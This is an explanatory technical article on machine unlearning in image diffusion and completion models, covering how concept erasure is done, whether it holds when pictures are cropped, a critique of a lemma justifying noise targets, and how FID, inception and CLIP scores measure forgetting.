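# Does concept erasure in image diffusion models hold when the input picture is cropped or masked, and how is forgotten content detected?

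## How image models fill in pictures and how a class is removed

Concept erasure, or machine unlearning, changes a trained image model so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of object, an artistic style or a particular set of pictures. The motive is often legal, because privacy law in the European Union and elsewhere lets people demand the removal of their data, and deleting a photograph from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it. Developers could train a new model without the unwanted pictures, but Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models* that this is too expensive and too slow for individual requests. Erasure methods therefore adjust the weights of the finished model. Researchers then compare the original model with the adjusted one, which is called the unlearned model or, if it works from text, the erased model.

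One way to check whether a class was removed is to give the unlearned model part of a picture from that class, such as a church with its middle cut out, and look at what it generates in the gap.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. Their training starts from real pictures, to which a program adds Gaussian noise, a random speckle like that of an untuned television. At any given noise level the mixture is:

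noisy picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise grows. The clean picture keeps 90% of its strength at a = 0.81, where a viewer can easily see it, and 10% at a = 0.01, where a viewer sees little but static. A neural network called the denoiser takes the noisy picture and the noise level and estimates the added noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise.

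Generation runs the other way, from pure noise through less and less noisy pictures to a final one, as described in *On Conditioning the Input Noise for Controlled Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2022). At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise and the program removes some of it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. Stable Diffusion runs these steps on a latent, a compressed array of numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

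A text prompt steers the run by changing the denoiser's estimates. A text encoder converts the words into numbers, which enter the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, the parts of the network that relate regions of the picture to words of the prompt. On their own these layers often steer too weakly, so most systems add a further push, classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the program drops the prompt at random in some share of cases, and the same network thus learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation it makes both estimates and combines them. *DiffuVST* (2023), a paper on visual storytelling, gives the rule as:

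guided estimate = (1 + w) × estimate with prompt − w × estimate without prompt

The guided estimate equals the estimate with the prompt plus w times the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. A larger weight w makes the pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less.

Suppose an engineer erases "church" by editing the model so that the word yields the same estimate as no prompt. The difference term is then zero at every step, whatever the value of w, so the word no longer has any influence. The model still produces a picture, though, and the rest of the network may retain what it learned about how churches look.

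### Filling in a missing region

An image-completion model generates an image from part of a picture, whereas Stable Diffusion generates one from a text prompt. The papers call image-completion models image-to-image generative models, a wider term that also covers models for tasks such as colouring a grey photograph. Image completion includes inpainting, which fills a hole inside a picture, and outpainting (or uncropping), which extends a picture beyond its edges. Outpainting is harder because there is less surrounding image to constrain the result.

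Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Palette*, built a diffusion model of this kind, and Li and colleagues later ran their diffusion experiments on an open re-implementation of it. At every step, Palette's denoiser receives the noisy picture it is cleaning, stacked with the partly hidden source picture. It receives no text, class label or map of where the hole is. The program fills the hole with Gaussian noise, and the training loss counts only the hidden pixels. A Palette run therefore normally starts with noise in the hole. For pictures that the model should have forgotten, Li and colleagues want the hole to contain noise at the end as well.

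An image-completion model that has had no class removed can often fill in a missing region plausibly from the visible part of the picture. Saharia and colleagues cut a 128 × 128 pixel square from the middle of 256 × 256 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and used Palette to fill the hole. A separate classifier correctly classified 69.3% of the completed pictures, compared with 74.6% of the originals. The classifier's input also included the real surroundings, so the 69.3% does not reflect only what Palette generated.

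The cropping experiments use two other designs besides diffusion. A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts a picture into square patches, hides many of them at random and learns to rebuild the hidden ones from the rest. It is trained to minimise the average squared error between rebuilt and real pixels, which often gives lower-quality pictures than the other designs. A VQ-GAN (vector-quantised generative adversarial network) represents a picture as a grid of entries from a learned codebook and converts the grid back into pixels. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell its output from real photographs. The experiments use the VQ-GAN from MAGE, a model that learns to predict missing entries of such a grid.

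Li and colleagues describe all three in one scheme. An operation removes part of the picture, an encoder turns what remains into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers into a complete picture. The removed part can be a square in the middle, a strip along one side or a random scatter of patches.

In this literature, "centre crop" means removing the middle of the picture, not keeping it as in photography. Li and colleagues give the size of the hole in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. A picture of 256 × 256 pixels holds 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Removing 8 × 8 patches leaves a hole of 128 × 128 pixels, which is 25% of the picture. Removing 4 × 4 patches takes out 6.25%. The MAE works on pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so a hole of the same size takes up a larger share.

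| Model | Picture (pixels) | Hole (pixels) | Share of the picture missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and VQ-GAN, 8 × 8 patches | 256 × 256 | 128 × 128 | 25% |
| Diffusion and VQ-GAN, 4 × 4 patches | 256 × 256 | 64 × 64 | 6.25% |
| MAE, 8 × 8 patches | 224 × 224 | 128 × 128 | about 33% |
| MAE, 4 × 4 patches | 224 × 224 | 64 × 64 | about 8% |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting, Lu and colleagues | 512 × 512 | 225 × 225 | about 19% |

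### What the model should lose and what it should keep

An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, the pictures or classes that the model should forget, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before. In the usual formal definition, which *LoReUn* (2025) follows, the forget set is part of the training data and the retain set is all the rest. Li and colleagues instead drew 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random as the forget set and another 100 as the retain set. For the diffusion model they used Places-365, a collection of scene photographs, and drew 50 of its 365 classes for each set. Most classes therefore belong to neither set, and the ImageNet retain scores cover only a tenth of its classes.

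In text-to-image models, the target is usually a word or a name. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) treats it as a part of the prompt, such as "church" in "a church by a lake", and says the model should stop generating content related to that part. In *Controllable Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models via ε-Constrained Optimization*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish erasure in text-to-image models, which removes a concept such as Van Gogh's style, from unlearning in completion models, which removes what the model learned from a specific set of samples.

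The fields also differ on what a model should produce after unlearning. Li and colleagues say a model has "truly unlearned" a picture when it can no longer faithfully rebuild it from partial information. A coherent but wrong filling, such as a barn in place of a church, would meet that definition, but they aim to fill the missing area with noise, for reasons related to how far the output can be from the real pictures. To do this, they retrain only the encoder and leave the decoder unchanged.

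Text-to-image models rarely produce noise after a concept is erased. Lu and colleagues observe that a model that has lost "dog" will often respond to a prompt for a dog with a coherent picture of something unrelated. Researchers commonly count this as success, because an ordinary model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. Lu and colleagues reasonably doubt this inference, since a model that could still generate dogs, but was no longer guided to them by the prompt, would behave the same way. They distinguish erasure that steers generation away from a concept ("guidance-based avoidance") from erasure that makes the concept itself unlikely ("destruction-based removal"), and add that some methods do not fit clearly into either category.

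They compared seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, counting the two variants of ESD separately:

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model to lose whatever a given prompt names. The variant ESD-u changes the weights of the denoising network, and ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers.
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, so that another concept takes the place of the target while chosen concepts stay as they were. Lu and colleagues put an empty prompt in the target's place.
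- RECE also works by formula. It looks for text embeddings (the numerical form of a prompt) that would still regenerate the concept, removes them and repeats the search.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept, 500 of them in this comparison, so that the model becomes less likely to produce such pictures. Li and colleagues tried the same idea on completion models under the name Max Loss.
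- The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept, records how the weights moved, and then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, meaning inputs that still bring the concept back, and then fine-tunes the model against them.

All seven methods work when a user simply asks for the erased object. A classifier found that object in 4.4% of pictures after UCE, the highest rate of the seven, and in none after STEREO. The methods differ more in how well the model can still produce other objects. When Lu and colleagues asked for objects they had not erased, the classifier recognised those objects in 75.0% of pictures after UCE but in only 52.2% after gradient ascent.

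### Two literatures and two meanings of "survives"

The systematic cropping experiments, which varied the size and position of the hole, used completion models. Li and colleagues did not test text-to-image generation and named it as future work. Lu and colleagues tested erased text-to-image models on masked pictures, but the mask was always a central square of a fixed size. Judging whether concept erasure holds under cropping therefore requires combining both sets of results.

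A result from one field does not automatically hold in the other. In a completion model, the user supplies only the visible region as a condition, and Li and colleagues retrain the encoder that takes it in. ESD-x, UCE and RECE instead edit the cross-attention layers, where the words of a prompt enter. A masked picture reaches the denoiser by a route that these edits do not change, so the methods could thoroughly erase a concept from prompted images yet do little to stop the model from completing a picture of it.

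The phrase "survives cropping" also covers two questions that need different experiments. The first is whether forgetting holds when a different part of the picture is missing. An unlearned model might fill a hole in the middle with noise and still complete the right half of the same church, because other pixels are now visible. To test this, an experimenter keeps the model fixed and moves, enlarges or scatters the missing region. The second is whether the visible part of a picture brings the forgotten content back. A text-to-image model may have stopped responding to the word "church" but still complete one when given a nave and half a steeple. To test this, an experimenter compares the model's output from the prompt alone with its output from the prompt and part of a picture.

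The two questions are closely related for completion models, where every test already includes a visible region and only its shape changes. They are more distinct for erased text-to-image models, and a positive result there is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues reason that a model with no knowledge of a concept should not be able to inpaint it correctly. This is reasonable if the hole is large enough to cover the concept's distinguishing features. If the hole is small, a model could extend a wall and a roofline without knowing anything about churches, and the finished picture would still show a church because most of it was in the input.

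## Why noise was chosen as the sign of forgetting

Li and colleagues derive their noise target from a mathematical argument that Feng and colleagues later adopted. One step of the argument, Lemma 1, is false. The training method can run without the lemma, so the experimental results are still valid, but the remaining reasons for choosing noise are convenience and the purpose of the erasure.

### From two goals to a Gaussian target

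Li and colleagues begin with two goals. On the retain set, the unlearned model's pictures should have the same probability distribution as the original model's. On the forget set, the two distributions should differ as much as possible. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is:

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

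For continuous quantities, such as brightness, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. If P is a fair coin, its divergence from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and from a coin that lands heads 99% of the time it is 1.61. Its divergence from a coin that never lands tails is infinite, because the formula then divides by zero. The order of P and Q also matters. If P is the coin that never lands tails and Q is the fair coin, the divergence is 0.69.

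The two goals combine into one objective, which training should make as small as possible:

D(real retain pictures‖generated retain pictures) − α × D(real forget pictures‖generated forget pictures)

The positive number α sets how much weight forgetting gets. Real pictures replace the original model's outputs here, which assumes that the original model rebuilds its inputs almost perfectly.

Because of the minus sign, training could lower the objective forever by making the forget-set output stranger and stranger. Li and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions lie at an infinite divergence from any given one. Their construction removes all probability from some outcome that occurs in the data and spreads it over the others. Since a loss without a lower limit makes training unstable, they looked for a restriction under which the divergence has a finite maximum.

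The derivation constrains the generated pictures to have the same mean and covariance as the forget pictures. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. According to Lemma 1, among all distributions with mean zero and covariance Σ, the Gaussian distribution N(0, Σ) has the largest divergence from the data. Assuming a zero mean is harmless, since networks usually subtract the mean from their input pictures. If the lemma were true, forgetting would have a single best target at a finite distance. Training could then add a term that pulls the forget-set output towards Gaussian noise, instead of subtracting one that pushes it away from the pictures.

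### Testing Lemma 1

Li and colleagues credit the lemma to Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, and Feng and colleagues restate it with the same credit. The following check is not from either paper and uses only the definition of the divergence.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, whose values in the data follow N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An unlearned model could output N(0, 1) itself or the uniform distribution between −√3 and √3, in which all values in that range are equally likely. The uniform distribution also has mean 0, and its variance is its width squared divided by 12, which is (2√3)² / 12 = 1. Both outputs therefore satisfy the lemma's condition.

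The divergence of the data from the Gaussian output is 0 because the two are identical. The data's divergence from the uniform output is infinite because about 8% of the data lies beyond ±√3, where the uniform distribution has zero probability. The lemma implies that the Gaussian output is the furthest from the data, but here it is the nearest possible output.

The claim fails even if infinite values are excluded. Mixing a small share of N(0, 1) into the uniform distribution keeps the mean and variance the same and makes the divergence finite, but the divergence grows without limit as that share shrinks. The claim also fails for data that isn't Gaussian. For data spread uniformly between −√3 and √3, the divergence from the matching Gaussian is about 0.18, while the divergence from a coin flip between −1 and +1, which also has mean 0 and variance 1, is infinite. Of all Gaussian distributions,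 the one with the same mean and covariance as the data is the closest to the data in KL divergence.

The textbook theorem is about entropy, the average of −log P(x), which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. A related identity connects this to the divergence. If G is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as P, then:

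D(P‖G) = entropy of G − entropy of P

The theorem compares different distributions P with one fixed Gaussian. Lemma 1 instead fixes the data distribution and varies the other argument of the divergence, and the theorem gives no maximum for that case. The error may have come from confusing the two arguments.

Noise is a good training target for practical reasons. For a given covariance, Gaussian noise is the least structured output possible, with no edges or objects and no pattern beyond the correlations between pairs of pixels. It is also easy to generate, and the same method works for every forgotten class. These reasons do not establish that noise is the most complete form of forgetting. Even if the outputs have high entropy as a group, each one could still contain recoverable information about its input.

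### The loss that trains the encoder

For most image models, nobody can compute the KL divergence between two distributions of whole pictures, because a picture has too many dimensions. Li and colleagues replace it with mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another, and then relate mutual information to something a program can calculate.

Theorem 1 makes that connection. Its proof starts from InfoNCE, a known lower bound computed from K pairs, each a real picture and its reconstruction. The bound rises as each reconstruction's encoding becomes more similar to its partner's than to those of the other pictures, with similarity measured by the inner product. If all encodings have length 1, two encodings at distance ε have inner product 1 − ε²/2, so bringing the new encoder's output closer to the old encoder's raises the bound. The proof also assumes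 that the original model rebuilds pictures perfectly, that the unlearned model keeps the same decoder, and that the encoder exactly reverses the decoder.

The resulting loss, averaged over pictures and noise samples, has two terms:

loss = ‖E(cropped retain picture) − E₀(cropped retain picture)‖ + α × ‖E(cropped forget picture) − E₀(cropped noise)‖

E₀ is the fixed original encoder, and E is the copy being trained. The bars denote the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The first term keeps E's encoding of retain pictures close to E₀'s. The second moves E's encoding of a cropped forget picture towards E₀'s encoding of a noise image with the same crop. The unchanged decoder should therefore turn E's encoding of a cropped church picture into what the original model would have produced from cropped noise.

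Every batch contains equal numbers of retain and forget pictures. Training took an hour on four GPUs for VQ-GAN and the MAE, and an hour and a half on eight for the diffusion model. Li and colleagues set α, the weight of forgetting, to 0.25 after trying values from 0.01 to 1. They judged the results partly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger the further generated pictures lie from real ones. With VQ-GAN, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the forget-set FID from 101.2 to 169.4, but raising it to 0.25 and then 1 increased the FID only to 183.4 and 184.6. The retain-set FID rose only from 90.8 to 94.7 over the whole range. In this test, the exact value of α made little difference above a low threshold. The FID values are not comparable with the main results because the test used 500 pictures per set, a tenth of the number in the main experiments.

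Theorem 1 supports the first term of the loss better than the second. The training program draws its noise images at random, independently of the forget pictures, so the mutual information between a model's completion of a church and the noise image in the same batch is zero, however long training lasts. Because the next noise image is unpredictable, the encoder best reduces the second term by giving every forget picture the same encoding, near the center of the noise encodings. The loss is still a workable way to stop reconstruction, but its minimum is a single typical encoding of noise, not the full Gaussian distribution of outputs that the derivation was meant to produce.

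The diffusion version differs in what the noise replaces. Of the two pictures that Palette's denoiser receives, Li and colleagues replace only the noisy one in the forget term and keep the source picture with its hole:

α × ‖E(cropped forget picture, noisy forget picture, noise level) − E₀(cropped forget picture, pure noise, noise level)‖

The retain term has the same form as before, except that both encoders also take the noisy retain picture as input. Palette's encoder passes outputs from several stages to the decoder, so the program joins them into one long list before measuring the distance.

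In VQ-GAN and the MAE, the target contains no trace of the church, but in the diffusion model, the original encoder still receives the visible part of the church when it computes the target. Training therefore puts little pressure on the new encoder to discard information about the visible walls and steeple. It should instead lose information about the noisy picture, because the target is computed from an unrelated noise sample. Without that information, the denoiser cannot estimate which speckle is present and so cannot remove it. This probably explains why static remains in the hole at the end of a run. If so, the method stops the model from denoising forget pictures and may leave much of its knowledge of churches in place.

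Feng and colleagues keep the Gaussian target but compare the finished outputs of the two models, where Li and colleagues compare encodings, and they update the decoder as well. They also treat forgetting as a constraint. The distance between the forget-set output and the noise reference must fall below a limit ε, and the model is trained to do as well as possible on the retain set within that limit. Raising ε allows less complete forgetting in exchange for better pictures of retained content.

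### Uncorrelated noise in place of matched noise

Lemma 1 specifies noise with the covariance of the forget pictures, but the experiments used white noise, in which each pixel value is independent of all the others. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so its covariance matrix has almost 40 billion entries and takes up about 144 gigabytes. To find a simpler alternative, Li and colleagues examined the covariance matrices of three collections of small pictures: the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they converted to grey. Most off-diagonal entries, which describe pairs of different pixels, were close to zero. They therefore set all off-diagonal entries to zero and every diagonal entry to one, which gives the identity matrix, the covariance of white noise.

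In photographs, unlike in noise, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values because they belong to the same wall or patch of sky. This is consistent with the finding that most entries in the covariance matrix are close to zero. In a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, each pixel has at most eight immediate neighbours among 1,023 others, so even perfect correlation between neighbours would affect fewer than 1% of the entries. A strong correlation can also appear as a small covariance, since no covariance can exceed 0.25 if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

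The shortcut undermines a claim about privacy. Li and colleagues argue that if generated pictures share the mean and covariance of the forget set, an observer will find it statistically hard to tell whether a picture belongs to that set. White noise doesn't share the covariance. Suppose that neighbouring pixels in photographs have a correlation of 0.95 and that each pixel has variance 1. The difference between two neighbours then has a variance of 0.1 in photographs and 2 in white noise. A short program could tell the two apart, and so could a person looking at them. Using the exact covariance would not help much, because it describes only pairs of pixels. It would give soft, cloudy textures without sharp edges, which viewers would still recognise as artificial.

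Li and colleagues expect the exact covariance to make forget-set pictures worse, and so strengthen forgetting, but they leave it to future work. By their own measure, the opposite should happen, because white noise is further from photographs than matched noise is. When every pixel has variance 1, the data's divergence from white noise exceeds its divergence from matched noise by −½ log(det Σ), where det Σ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. For the two neighbouring pixels above, the gap is 1.16. Using white noise as a shortcut therefore increases the distance from photographs at the expense of concealment.

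Li and colleagues also tested whether the noise has to be Gaussian. They trained VQ-GAN and the MAE again with noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, generated 500 pictures for each of the two sets, and compared the results for central holes of several sizes. Gaussian noise generally led to more complete forgetting. The FID was higher on the forget set, a classifier labelled the pictures less confidently, and the pictures resembled the real ones less in content. Li and colleagues present this as confirmation of Lemma 1.

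The comparison between Gaussian and uniform noise changes both the strength of the noise and the shape of its distribution. The Gaussian noise has a variance of 1, while uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a variance of one third. Uniform noise between −√3 and √3 would have matched the Gaussian variance and isolated the effect of shape. Gaussian noise worked better in two models, but perhaps only because it was stronger.

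### Noise or a plausible replacement

Some researchers object to noise even as a practical convention. *Realistic Image-to-Image Machine Unlearning via Decoupling and Knowledge Retention* (Varshney and Torra, 2025) starts from the usual aim of unlearning, which is a model like one trained without the forget set. Such a model would still handle unfamiliar pictures fairly well, because it would have learned general patterns from the rest of the data, so it would not output Gaussian noise. For example, a model trained on the 900 ImageNet classes outside the forget set of Li and colleagues would still have seen many walls, roofs and skies, and would probably fill in the missing middle of a church with some kind of building.

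Noise goes too far by this standard, and it can also indicate which images were on a removal list. If a person has asked a company to remove their photographs, anyone with copies can crop them, run them through the model, and see which ones produce noise in the missing area. Filling that area with plausible content would reveal less.

Varshney and Torra propose that an unlearned model should treat forget pictures as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. They first train the model to do worse on the forget set, then fine-tune it on the retain set to repair the damage. Their formal criterion requires the model's output on a forget picture to differ from the original model's by at least a threshold λ. The criterion fits their argument imperfectly, because noise would pass easily but a model that had never seen a church could fail if the surroundings left only one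 sensible way to continue a wall. They also concede that when the forget set consists of individual pictures, fine-tuning on similar retain pictures can bring the forgotten patterns back.

Their objection to measuring forgetting by poor scores alone is stronger, since noise scores badly whether or not the data still influences the model. They suggest instead that, before unlearning, an auditor fine-tune the model on altered versions of the pictures to be forgotten until it reproduces a distinctive mark. If the mark still appears after unlearning, those pictures still influence the model.

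The two papers that use noise contain a partial answer to this criticism. Li and colleagues require only that the model fail to rebuild the picture, not that it behave like a retrained model, which is rarely available for comparison at this scale. Noise also makes failure easy to see. If a model paints a new steeple, an examiner must decide whether it is generic or partly remembered, but static doesn't raise that question at first sight. Feng and colleagues add that legal duties put complete forgetting ahead of picture quality. Li and colleagues also tried training the model to answer forget pictures with retain pictures instead of noise, but this left VQ-GAN's completions of forgotten classes almost unchanged. This was a crude version of a replacement target, because a randomly chosen retain picture rarely fits the surroundings.

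Noise still reveals that a class was removed. How much this matters depends on why the developer removed it. Noise in the missing area does little harm when the aim is to block pornography, because it works like an open refusal, but it can expose a person who privately requested the removal.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, tried to produce convincing replacements for forgotten classes. They observed that a naive method could output noise for these classes, which would count as unlearning but would be of little use to, say, an artist who wants only a recognisable style removed. They therefore scored the quality of the replacement pictures as well as the absence of the forgotten class.

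Their method leaves the weights of the original model alone and changes how it generates. The image model they used is a transformer that receives a class label and builds a picture from codebook entries, one after another. At every step it gives each possible entry a score, and a higher score makes that entry more likely. Merchant and Levy fine-tuned one copy of the model on the forget set and another on the retain set, and adjusted the scores as follows:

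new score = original score + s × (score from the retain copy − score from the forget copy)

Entries that the forget copy favours become less likely, and the strength s sets by how much. A second, rank-based version bans the k entries whose scores in the original model most exceed their scores in the retain copy.

The experiment split ImageNet's dog classes at random into a forget half and a retain half. GPT-4o-mini, a model that reads pictures and text, judged whether each picture contained the class named by its label. The VQAScore is the mean probability it gave to "yes". Other models compared each picture with one from the unmodified model and chose the better one, so a result of 50% means equal quality. The last column of the table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices, and two other judges gave similar results.

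| Setting | VQAScore, retained classes | VQAScore, forgotten classes | Forgotten-class pictures preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96% | 97% | – |
| s = 1 | 96% | 20% | 38% |
| s = 5 | 96% | 1% | 31% |
| Rank-based, k = 250 | 95% | 20% | 20% |

At s = 1, the mean VQAScore on forgotten classes fell from 97% to 20%, while the score on retained classes did not change. The judges still preferred 38% of the forgotten-class pictures to the original model's, so the pictures were clearly worse on average but far from noise. The rank-based version reached the same VQAScore, but its pictures were noticeably worse, so methods that remove a class equally thoroughly can differ in how good their replacements look. Merchant and Levy estimate that a user would need two attempts on average to get a picture that lacks the forgotten class and is at least as good as before.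 At a preference rate of 31%, the average is closer to three.

The replacements also became more like the dogs that the model was meant to keep. At s = 5, the FID between forgotten-class pictures and baseline pictures of the forgotten classes rose from 18.0 to 31.6, while the FID to baseline pictures of the retained classes fell from 30.1 to 25.8. Requests for a forgotten breed thus tended to produce pictures closer to other breeds, roughly as the critics of noise would expect from a model that had never seen the forgotten breed.

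Merchant and Levy call their image results preliminary. They tested a transformer that generates images from class labels, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work if the model received half a picture of a dog from a forgotten breed. The original weights also contain the forgotten breeds, and running the model without the two fine-tuned copies would bring them back. In Lu and colleagues' terms, this is avoidance rather than removal, so a convincing replacement is no better proof of forgetting than a square of noise.

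## What the scores measure and how they read noise

An unlearned model given a church picture with a hole in it can fill the hole with more church, with something clean but different, such as a barn, or with noise. Researchers have thousands of pictures to check, so they rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores were designed to measure the quality of generated pictures, but in unlearning papers, a worse score on the forget set counts as success. Noise is only one of several possible causes of a bad score.

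Li and colleagues report FID, the inception score (IS) and a similarity score computed with CLIP. Work on text-to-image models relies more on classifiers and, increasingly, on vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture.

### Fréchet inception distance

FID compares two sets of pictures. A program passes every picture through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before it assigns a label. These numbers, called features, describe shapes and textures. The program then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

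FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, whose means are m₁ and m₂ and whose standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the formula becomes:

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose this feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in real church pictures. In barn pictures, its mean is higher and its standard deviation is the same. Noise pictures look nearly alike, so the feature hardly varies among them. With the invented values below, barns and noise are the same distance from churches.

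| Output | Mean | Standard deviation | FID to real churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Barns | 15 | 4 | 25 + 0 = 25 |
| Noise | 13 | 0 | 9 + 16 = 25 |

A high FID therefore shows that the outputs differ from the real pictures, but not that they are noise. Li and colleagues compared noise with retain pictures as the training target. For the diffusion model, the forget-set FID was 107.9 with noise and 104.7 with retain pictures, and the CLIP similarity was 0.69 for both, so one could not tell from these scores alone which model had learned to produce noise.

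FID also depends on the number of pictures scored. Li and colleagues scored VQ-GAN's completions of retain pictures and got an FID of 15.0 with 5,000 pictures and 92.7 with 500, at the same hole size and forgetting weight. Computing FID requires estimating a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries. With only 500 pictures, the estimate is poor, and this error alone raises the FID.

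The meaning of an FID score also depends on the reference pictures. Li and colleagues compute FID against real pictures and want it to be high on the forget set. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* compares the unlearned model's pictures with the original model's, and a lower score is better. When the erased concept is an object, both models receive prompts for other things, so this FID measures damage to unrelated content.

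A low value of this second kind can mean that the erasure barely changed the model. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compared erasure methods on SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps. With one step, ESD had an average FID of 0.61 on unrelated content, by far the lowest of the methods. But a classifier failed to find the erased concept in only 17.2% of ESD's pictures, against 17.8% for the unmodified model.

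### Inception score

The inception score uses only the generated pictures and a classifier's label probabilities for them:

IS = exp(average over pictures of D(label probabilities for the picture‖average label probabilities))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high when the classifier gives one label a high probability for each picture and that label varies from picture to picture. It ranges from 1 to the number of labels. If the classifier gave one label a probability of 1 for every picture, and the pictures were spread evenly over 100 labels, the score would be 100.

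Noise pictures all receive similar label probabilities, so each divergence is close to 0 and the score is close to exp(0) = 1. A thousand flawless pictures of a single class, such as barns or churches, would also score about 1 because they all have the same label. The inception score therefore can't be used to test whether a model has forgotten a single class.

The score is more informative when the forget set contains many classes, like the 100 ImageNet classes that Li and colleagues used. The original model's completions then vary in content, and a drop after unlearning means the new completions are less recognisable or less varied. But the score could stay the same if the unlearned model replaced each forgotten class with clean images of a different class. Because the formula doesn't compare the completions with the real pictures, a high score is compatible with both complete forgetting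 and none.

### CLIP similarity

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers of equal length. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The value is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

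Li and colleagues call their score a "CLIP embedding distance", but their appendix defines it as a cosine similarity, so a higher value means that two pictures are closer. It is not entirely clear which pictures they compared, because the appendix mentions completions from the original and the unlearned model, whereas the main text mentions generated and real pictures. The results fit the main text, because the original diffusion model scores 0.88 on the retain set and would have scored 1 if its completions had been compared with themselves.

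When completions are compared with the real picture, a completion that shows the church should score about as high as the original model's completions, and one that shows a barn or noise should score lower. There is no score below which a completion must be noise, and a barn that resembles the church in colour and setting may still score high.

Researchers also score how similar a picture is to a text, such as "a photo of a church". The score should be higher for a church than for a barn or noise, but the gap can be very small. In *MOSAIC*, Ko, Kim and Lee (2026) erased two cartoon characters at once from scenes made by the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev. The erasure success rate was 4% for the weakest method and 55% for the strongest, but the average similarity between the pictures and the erased characters' names fell only from 0.267 to 0.233.

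*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* found a similar problem with nudity and Van Gogh's style. It took pictures the original model made with and without the target words in the prompt, and compared each kind with both versions of the prompt. The four sets of similarities overlapped heavily, so a single picture's score does not reliably indicate whether the target is present.

A variant called CLIP accuracy compares each picture with two texts and counts how often the picture is closer to the right one. It was correct for more than 99% of pictures from every source when the texts named objects, "church" and "bird", but for only 66% of real paintings with and without Van Gogh's style. The choice of the second text also affects what the result means. A barn is probably closer to "church" than to "bird", so it could count as a church that survived erasure. The score also matches noise to one of the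 two texts, although neither describes it.

### Why the visible region hides noise

Cropping complicates all of these scores because part of the scored picture comes from the input. If a 256 × 256 pixel picture has a 128 × 128 pixel hole, the surroundings make up three quarters of the area. When a program scores the whole picture, the real walls and steeple around the hole can keep the CLIP similarity high even if the hole contains only noise.

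A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size of this dilution effect. Suppose that a picture's embedding were an average of one vector for the surroundings and one for the hole, weighted by area. Suppose also that the vectors for the surroundings, the real middle and the noise all had length 1 and were at right angles to each other. The similarity between the real picture and the same picture with noise in the hole would then be:

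0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90

For a 64 × 64 pixel hole, the result would be 0.996. Real values may be much lower, because CLIP doesn't combine regions this simply and strong noise can disturb the embedding of the whole picture. Still, the calculation shows that a similarity of 0.9 is compatible with the model having reconstructed nothing in the hole.

Li and colleagues do not state whether their scores cover the whole picture or only the hole, but their CLIP values suggest the whole picture. For the unlearned diffusion model, the forget-set similarity was 0.69 with the larger hole and 0.88 with the smaller one, although their example pictures show noise in both holes. If they had scored only the hole, the similarity should have been low both times.

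The inception scores are harder to explain. If the classifier received the whole picture, a smaller hole should give a higher score because more recognisable content remains. The original MAE fits this pattern, as its forget-set score rose from 17.4 to 46.6 when the hole shrank. But the score fell from 20.6 to 14.2 for the original VQ-GAN and from 23.1 to 11.2 for the original diffusion model. Li and colleagues don't explain why, so comparisons of inception scores across hole sizes are unreliable.

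Whole-picture scores are still useful when the original model fills the same hole in the same pictures. The surroundings then raise the scores of the original and unlearned models equally, so the difference between them reflects what changed in the hole. In the diffusion model, the forget-set similarity dropped by 0.20 with the larger hole and by 0.08 with the smaller one. The smaller drop does not mean that the model forgot less, since the smaller hole was a quarter of the size.

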